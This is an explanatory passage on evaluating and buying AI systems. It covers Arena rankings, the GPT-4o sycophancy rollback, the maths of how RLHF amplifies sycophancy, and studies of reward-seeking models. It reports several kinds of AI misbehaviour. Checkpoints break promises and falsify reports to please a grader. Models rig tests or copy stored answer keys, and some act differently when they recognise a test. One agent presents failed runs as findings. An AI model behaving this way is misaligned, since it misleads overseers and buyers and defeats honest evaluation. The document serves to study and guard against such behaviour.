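The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and found no private tests by academic laboratories. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena had capacity to test, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests the old one did not make this clear.

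Developers can also learn from the questions visitors ask. To see how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result does not show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without becoming much better in general.

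### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), would make a repeat of Meta's launch harder. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A developer may offer a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version.

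Arena still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw those they don't want, so it has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation to publish every score. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This policy covers more models than LMArena's original proposal, which applied only to developers that had tested more than ten versions at once. The proposal required 2,000 new votes, but the current policy doesn't say how many are enough.

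A developer may also choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A buyer who uses the same model with different instructions could get answers in a very different style from those voters saw.

Arena has also improved its statistics. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 it began removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026, it started correcting for a tendency to favour the answer on the left in some contests. It also adjusts for style. None of these changes can correct for convincing mistakes, because a vote doesn't record which answer was right.

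Some of Arena's newer rankings depend less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, follows models as they carry out tasks and counts events such as retries and signs of disapproval from users. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index that measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion" in real sessions. These rankings are probably more useful than vote-based ones to a buyer who needs reliable work.

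### The GPT-4o update

While people who downloaded Llama 4 did not get the version that voters had liked, ChatGPT's users did get the model that test users had liked, but training had made it sycophantic. OpenAI described what happened in two 2025 posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to ChatGPT's users |
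| 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published its first explanation |
| 2 May | Published the longer account |

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some relied on it for very personal advice.

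OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

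A small calculation shows how an extra signal can tip the balance. A user describes a reckless business plan, and the model can answer candidly or with flattery. The main signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' feedback, flattery earns the higher total reward when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

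which means when w is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. At 25%, training still favours candour, and at 35% it favours flattery, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.

### The testers who thought something was off

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

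The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. A model trained to get more approval should do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its advice improves. The trial was like the first survey in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, where customers rated two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought.

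OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, pay more attention to its expert testers, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This is unusually direct evidence that training on customers' approval can make a commercial product worse. But it comes from OpenAI itself, which called its diagnosis an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI has published no experiment that separates these changes from the effect of the buttons. OpenAI discovered the problem quickly because it was monitoring a service with hundreds of millions of users. A company that sells a specialised system to thirty hospitals would have far less feedback to learn from.

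### How training amplifies agreement

Researchers had warned about this kind of feedback before the update. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing two answers sometimes chose a well-written one that agreed with a user's false belief over a correct one. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), Sharma's team also found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

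Shapira and colleagues worked out when training turns such a preference into more sycophancy. Their analysis covers the common form of RLHF, with its penalty for drifting from the original model. For a given request, let π₀(y) be the original probability of answer y, π(y) its probability after training, r(y) its reward, and β the strength of the training. At the best compromise between reward and penalty, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no further benefit. This requires

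r(y) − (1/β) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

to be the same for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward.

Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The average of g, or E[g], is the original rate of agreement. After training, the rate is E[g × e^(βr)] / Z. Subtracting the old rate from the new one, and using the fact that Z = E[e^(βr)], gives

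change in agreement = (E[g × e^(βr)] − E[g] × E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have larger factors, on average, than other answers. With weak training, the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r), so comparing the average rewards of agreeing and non-agreeing answers is enough to tell whether agreement will become more common.

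As an example, take a user who believes that antibiotics will cure a cold, and a model with three possible answers. The strength of training is β = ln 2, so each extra point of reward doubles an answer's factor:

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 50% | 1 | 2 | 42% |
| Agrees with the user | 30% | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Avoids the question | 20% | 0 | 1 | 8% |

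Here Z is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.4, and the covariance is 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.48. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.20, which is the rise in agreement from 30% to 50%. The correct answer became less common even though it scored higher than avoiding the question. Doubling β would raise agreement to 69%.

The same training would help if raters preferred corrections to agreement. With a reward of 2 for correcting the user and 1 for agreeing, agreement would fall from 30% to 21%. The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If the model was already confident of the facts, agreeing 1% of the time and correcting the user 79% of the time, the rewards in the table would raise agreement to only 2%.

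A company can get a similar effect without changing the model by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward. In the example, agreement would rise from 30% to 51% with two answers and to 76% with four. Testing many versions of a chatbot on Arena and releasing the favourite applies the same kind of selection to whole models.

### When raters' preferences favour agreement

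Whether the reward favours agreement depends on how raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. In the usual Bradley–Terry version of reward learning, it depends on the average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer.

The average reward can therefore favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs of answers. In nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer (log-odds of 0.41). In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so dangerous that only 1% prefer it (log-odds of −4.60). Raters prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, which slightly favours correction. A few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery, provided that raters recognise the dangerous answers.

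Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief may think an answer that agrees with it is right, while an independent rater might know better. If the conjecture is true, it applies to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button and to Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. It would also apply to a hospital or law firm that asks its staff to try a chatbot and say how much they like it.

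### Measuring the bias and correcting it

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

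They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before. When measuring the rewards, the researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so those answers may differ from what it would write unprompted. They did not test large companies' private reward models. The paper cites 2025 research that still found sycophancy in leading models.

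The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average factor for agreeing answers and m₀ the average for the rest. If the result is negative, no penalty is necessary. In the antibiotics example, m₁ is 4 and m₀ is (0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.7, or about 1.71, so the penalty is about 1.22 points. Training then leaves agreement at 30%, raises correct answers from 50% to 58% and lowers evasive ones from 20% to 12%. The model keeps what the reward taught it about the other two answers. But it still agrees with the false belief as often as it did originally, because the penalty only prevents an increase.

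Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the result of training as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers. To use the correction, a developer would need to know which of a user's beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement, even when an answer only implies it. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

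## Models that aim at what their grader wants

GPT-4o could become sycophantic without any information about ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. A more capable model might infer what will grade its answer and what earns a high score, then write the answer to match. This is the hardest to observe of the three ways evaluator-directed persuasion can reach a buyer.

### A habit or an aim

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and fits its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches the model at work. The definition covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

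Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways), and a model can do either without the other, as Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains with four examples:

| | Does not think about reward | Thinks about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the designers intended | Solves a programming task as asked | Could rig the program to pass its tests, but expects a grader to notice, so solves the task properly |
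| Does something else that scores well | A boat in a racing game circles for points and never finishes | Rigs the program because this will score higher |

The top right example matters most to a buyer, because this model's good behaviour in a test says little about work that nobody checks.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model that exaggerates features its judge happens to like, such as length and politeness, from one that treats the judge as something to manipulate. It argues that stronger training pushes models from the first behaviour to the second.

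### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one give the same answers. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

A sentence in the prompt would be the simplest way to change the belief, but models often don't take such sentences at face value. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test, and wrote its code the way the users liked. The researchers therefore put the information into the model's training:

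1. They described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader favours double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership favours single ones.
2. A language model turned this description into about 9,200 news articles, memos, papers and other documents, half of them about each party's preference.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
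4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

The documents described what each party rewards but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = share of double quotation marks when the grader favours them − share when the other party does

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

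The test needs two parties whose preferences conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. One model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership would want it too. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's style may be trying to help users, unless it has learned that users want the opposite.

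Højmark and colleagues compared four parties: the grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They included the law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code. They also used three style choices, none with a right answer. For each version of the model they studied, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of party pair (six), style choice (three) and direction (two).

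### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (saved copies from different stages) of one training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of the four was the o3 that customers used.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, which suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to its grader specifically. The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on moral dilemmas and on a set of standard programming exercises.

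Nobody is harmed by the wrong quotation marks, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. To finish a programming task, the model needs a certain editing tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. This time, the documents described one party as rewarding finished tasks at any cost and the other as demanding honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

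| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers mainly use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, because percentages are hard to compare when some are close to 0 or 100. The belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint (0.40/0.60 against 0.24/0.76) and by about 68 at the late one (0.87/0.13 against 0.09/0.91).

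The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

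In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then writes that the grader runs tests on the code and would fail an unfinished task, so the checkpoint makes the promise and breaks it. But such written reasoning is not a reliable measure. In other tests that mentioned graders directly, the early and late checkpoints wrote about their grader almost equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

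### How far to trust the measurement

To check their method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, which may explain the error. A change in the gap during training is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap at any one time.

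The method also found a larger gap in models whose training had rewarded cheating. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two open models on programming tasks until they learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problem. For one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the one that cheated.

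The change might occur because later checkpoints recall the documents better. The stable gaps between the other parties do not rule this out, because a model that had always slightly favoured its grader, and treated users and the law equally, would show a growing gap only for the grader as its recall improved. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

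They also list limits that more analysis of the same data cannot remove. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run of one model, and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the model in ways nobody checked. Some other influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might outweigh the grader.

In December, vigji tried to repeat the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This was a project by one participant in a training course, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents did not work well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all such training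 has the effect seen in o3.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Evolutionary biology offers a way to think about which traits spread during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in a model's traits follow the Price equation, which biologists use for changes in a population. In its simplest form it is

change in how common a trait is = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

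For a language model, an answer's fitness is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. The formula for sycophancy in the previous section has the same form, with agreement as the trait. A trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur in answers that are rewarded. Reasoning about the grader would therefore become more common if it led to answers that score above average.

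Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments (types of task together with their scoring).

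The prediction rests on the assumption that what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. Suppose that a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of training evenly over N environments, and that a share t of each lesson carries over from one environment to another. A strategy that works everywhere then gets the equivalent of

(1,000 / N) × (1 + t × (N − 1))

rounds of practice in each environment, while a trick that works in only one gets 1,000 / N:

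| Environments | Trick for one environment | General strategy, 10% carries over | General strategy, everything carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 190 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 | 1,000 |

If nothing carries over, the general strategy has no advantage, however varied the training is. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model of the same process, adds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate.

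Doing what the user asked also works on almost every training task, so the variety of tasks alone cannot explain why a model would learn to seek reward instead of learning to help. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader rewards something the user did not want, such as a program that passes its tests without working. Where the grader rewards what the user wanted, both strategies score equally well and training does not favour either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is "far from certain" that motives of this kind will arise, because developers can adjust training so that well-intentioned behaviour receives close to the highest reward.

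### Models that recognise a test

Some newer models show signs of keeping track of their grader, according to system cards, the reports that laboratories publish on their own models. Højmark and colleagues summarise several examples from 2026. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and did so more as training went on. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

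These results come from training rather than customers' trials, and Anthropic has since released newer models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, Højmark and colleagues also distinguish awareness of a grader from reward-seeking. A model may realise it is being scored and still give the answer it would have given anyway.

Models sometimes answer differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI has written that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour. If this happens in a buyer's trial, the results will not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 2% of its answers when it recognises a test and in 10% otherwise. If it recognises half of the trial's questions as a test, the buyer will measure an error rate of 6% but get 10%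 in ordinary use. Asking more questions would make the buyer more confident in the 6% figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

A model can also mistake real work for a test. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions a recent incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known product built to recognise a test. Software in about 11 million cars used clues such as speed and steering-wheel position to detect official emissions tests, then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust while driving, and US regulators made the deception public the following year. Volkswagen's engineers wrote this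 software on purpose, but an AI model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone at the company that made it intending this or knowing.

### From a grader to a buyer

For reward-seeking to mislead a procurement panel, several things would all have to be true, and the evidence for them gets thinner towards the end of the chain:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training with a grader makes a model more reward-seeking | Found in one run of o3, not found in Olmo 3 |
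| The tendency survives safety training and reaches customers | Signs of grader awareness in models later released, but no published measurement like the one on o3 |
| The model can tell that it is on trial | Seen in some laboratory tests, not studied in procurement |
| It treats the buyer as a grader | Conjecture |
| It performs better in the trial than in later use | Conjecture |

The fourth step is doubtful because a hospital panel's verdict, unlike a grader's score in training, usually doesn't change the model. When a panel rejects a product, the vendor loses a contract, but the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same, so the rejection doesn't train the model to please panels. The model could still respond to a panel as it did to graders in training, since models often carry behaviour over to similar situations, but nobody has shown this for a purchase.

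A model may treat a panel that asks it questions more like an ordinary user than a grader. The late o3 checkpoints tended to side with the grader against users, so a similar model might not try to please the panel. It might instead write for the scoring program used in its training, for example by producing code that passes the obvious tests but is hard to maintain. The buyer would still get a worse product, but from being ignored rather than won over.

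The model may also have no sign that a purchase is at stake. If a hospital tests a note-taking system on its normal consultations, a request during the trial looks just like one made a year later. A set of tidy sample cases with known answers is easier to recognise as a test.

A vendor could supply the missing sign, either in the system prompt or by training the model further on material about how customers choose. The o3 experiment shows that a few thousand documents about who rewards what can change a model's behaviour. A short note can sometimes change it too. When a user asked the late checkpoint for an odd number, and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, the checkpoint answered 4. No published study has tried either method with a real tender. A vendor might have a good reason to use one, because documents about what hospital reviewers look for could make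 a product more useful if the reviewers look for the right things.

Buyers differ less from training graders when they let software score bids, as the US Defense Department has begun to do. A bid that a model helped write, or its answers to a tender's test questions, would then go to the same kind of grader that scored its work in training.

A model can learn to cheat even if its vendor has given it rules against gaming tests. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow five rules, including "Never Game an Evaluation", and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating earned a reward. Without the rules, the same training raised the model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. The models with the rules also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules during this training. The rules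 still had some lasting effect. On short writing tasks, which were unlike the programming tasks, these models cheated less than the original model.

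## How a non-expert can buy AI well

A buyer who cannot judge an AI system can still test it on real work, make the seller pay for failures, look for a certificate or ask for help. These remedies work only if someone, not necessarily the buyer, can recognise a wrong answer.

### Testing on the buyer's own work

Ten successful demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten independent tasks without a failure. If ten vendors with such systems each demonstrate ten tasks, there is about a 99% chance that at least one completes all ten without a failure, and the buyer may well choose one that did.

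In general, a system that fails with probability p passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a buyer needs so many clean trials that a system failing at that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

For a failure rate of 1%, that is about 300 trials.

| True failure rate | Passes 10 trials in a row | Passes 50 | Passes 300 |
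|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

As the last row shows, a buyer who insists on no failures would still reject a system that fails only once in 1,000 tasks about a quarter of the time. A buyer can allow some failures by running more trials. One failure in about 475 trials, or two in about 630, supports the same conclusion as none in 300. But the buyer must fix the number of trials in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually see a lucky run.

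A buyer can run trials cheaply on finished cases, such as a hospital's old patient records or a law firm's closed files. If nobody on the staff can mark the answers, the buyer can hire an expert and check the expert's work by planting known mistakes. A reviewer who finds 10 of 20 planted mistakes probably misses about half of the real ones, so the buyer needs about 600 trials with no mistakes found instead of 300. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if the AI's training has made them convincing.

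The buyer also has to keep the test answers away from the system and its vendor. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, describes AI agents that reviewed commercial contracts and got all 47 test cases right. The agents had found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. Without access to those files, they got 68% right.

A mistake in the answer key revealed the cheating. The key required the agents to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no honest reviewer would do. Wahi now recommends planting such impossible cases, called canaries, and investigating any perfect score. A buyer can do the same at almost no cost, but a canary detects only copying, not whether a vendor has tuned its product to similar cases.

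Even a careful trial tests only one version of the product and catches only failures common enough to appear in a few hundred cases. The buyer should therefore keep the test cases secret and run them again after each major update.

### Why a public ranking is a poor substitute

A model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on real work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met this standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

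In an earlier round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An expert could see that the set-up was at fault, but a non-expert might have found the report impressive.

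Epoch's results are a better guide to Epoch's work than to anyone else's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used only 11 tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it poor at software engineering. They deliberately left out government work, so a public agency would learn little about its own tasks from their ranking.

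The software around a model also affects how well it performs. According to EconoTimes (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different set-up. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. Buyers should test the complete product they will use, because the underlying model's score may not apply to it.

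Benchmarks can still help a buyer draw up a shortlist, especially if the buyer looks at results for the kind of work they need done. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by three on software engineering.

Some governments have set up places to test AI products themselves. Chile's digital agency built a "sandbox" where it checks vendors' claims before full deployment, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. The organisation, which works on public purchasing, does not say how many claims passed. A government cannot test a product that does not exist yet. It has to judge the vendor's ability to build it instead, according to *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate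 Quality AI Products and Services*, from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that studies poorer countries. Paying in stages, with a test before each payment, would limit the loss from a bad choice.

### When a warranty separates good sellers from bad

A warranty can help a buyer who has no means of testing, because it costs more to offer on a bad product. Suppose that a seller earns a margin of 40 on each sale. A good product fails 2% of customers and a bad one fails 20%, and the seller promises to pay F to each customer whose product fails. The seller's average profit per sale is then

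- good product: 40 − 0.02F, which is positive if F is below 2,000
- bad product: 40 − 0.20F, which is negative if F is above 200

Only the good seller can therefore profit while offering a warranty that pays between 200 and 2,000. At 1,000, the good seller keeps 20 per sale and the bad one loses 160. Only the good seller would offer that warranty, so the buyer can tell the two apart without understanding the product.

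This breaks down if customers fail to notice failures or cause some of them:

| Situation | Payouts that only the good seller can afford |
|---|---|
| Customers notice every failure | 200 to 2,000 |
| Customers notice one failure in ten | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Customers' own mistakes add 10 points to both failure rates | 133 to 333 |

In the second situation, a warranty of 1,000 costs the bad seller only 20 per sale on average, so it can afford to offer the same warranty as the good seller. Warranties are therefore least informative for credence goods, even though buyers of those goods need them most.

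A 2011 paper by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter provides some evidence that liability works. In their laboratory market for credence goods, with 936 participants, buyers did much better when the rules required sellers to fix the buyer's problem, while letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. But these buyers could see afterwards whether their problem had been fixed, whereas buyers often can't tell afterwards whether a medical note contains an error.

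Commercial software contracts rarely promise a payout for wrong results. Many disclaim warranties and cap the seller's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Such a cap can make a warranty useless as a signal of quality. If the product in the example costs 100, a full refund is less than the 200 payout needed to deter the bad seller. That seller would pay out an average of 20 per sale and still gain 20.

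Sellers have good reason to be cautious about offering a warranty, because a faulty update can affect every customer on the same day. With 10,000 customers and a payout of 1,000 per claim, a good seller expects to pay 200,000 out of total margins of 400,000, but an update that failed everyone would cost it 10 million. A small company with little to lose might offer the warranty anyway and go bankrupt if it had to pay. Insurance could solve both problems if the insurer tested the product before covering it.

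Many AI products run on another company's model, so it is also often unclear who should give the warranty. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, has told the US government that making a platform provider answer for every aspect of a third party's AI is "irrational". But the provider can test the model, switch to another or demand a warranty from its maker more easily than the customer can. If the provider refuses all responsibility, the customer bears the risk despite knowing the least about the model.

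### Certificates and who pays for them

A certificate lets one expert's examination serve thousands of buyers. Its value depends on how many bad products pass. Suppose half of all products are good, and an assessor passes every good product and 20% of the bad ones. A certificate then raises the probability that a product is good from 50% to 83%.

The same certificate is weaker evidence of quality if the seller chooses the assessor. If the seller of a bad product can try three such assessors and show buyers only a pass, it has a 49% chance of getting a certificate. The probability that a certified product is good then falls to 67%, even though the assessors are as honest as before. If assessors who want repeat business pass 80% of bad products, that probability falls to 56%.

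The US government relies on assessors with this conflict of interest when it buys cloud computing. Companies hire and pay the firms that assess their security for FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), an April article for the news organisation ProPublica, warns that AI purchases could repeat the mistakes of the move to the cloud.

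FedRAMP's own reviewers can catch problems that a paid assessor misses, but they don't always stop the sale. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that government reviewers examined a Microsoft cloud product in 2024 and found its security documents so inadequate that they lacked confidence in its overall security. FedRAMP approved it anyway, and the purchase went ahead even though people inside the government had seen a problem, as happened with the military purchases of forecasts.

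Changing who pays the assessor can help. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied firms that audited factories' pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported far fewer polluting factories as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. A purchasing agency could do the same for AI by charging every bidder a testing fee and choosing the tester itself. An AI product's accuracy is harder to test than a factory's pollution, though, because the testers first have to agree on what counts as an error.

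A buyer must also check what a certificate covers. In November, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to gain FedRAMP's "Class C" certification through a new, faster process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). FedRAMP certifies that a service protects data, so the certification gives an agency no evidence that Perplexity's answers are accurate.

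### What purchasing rules require

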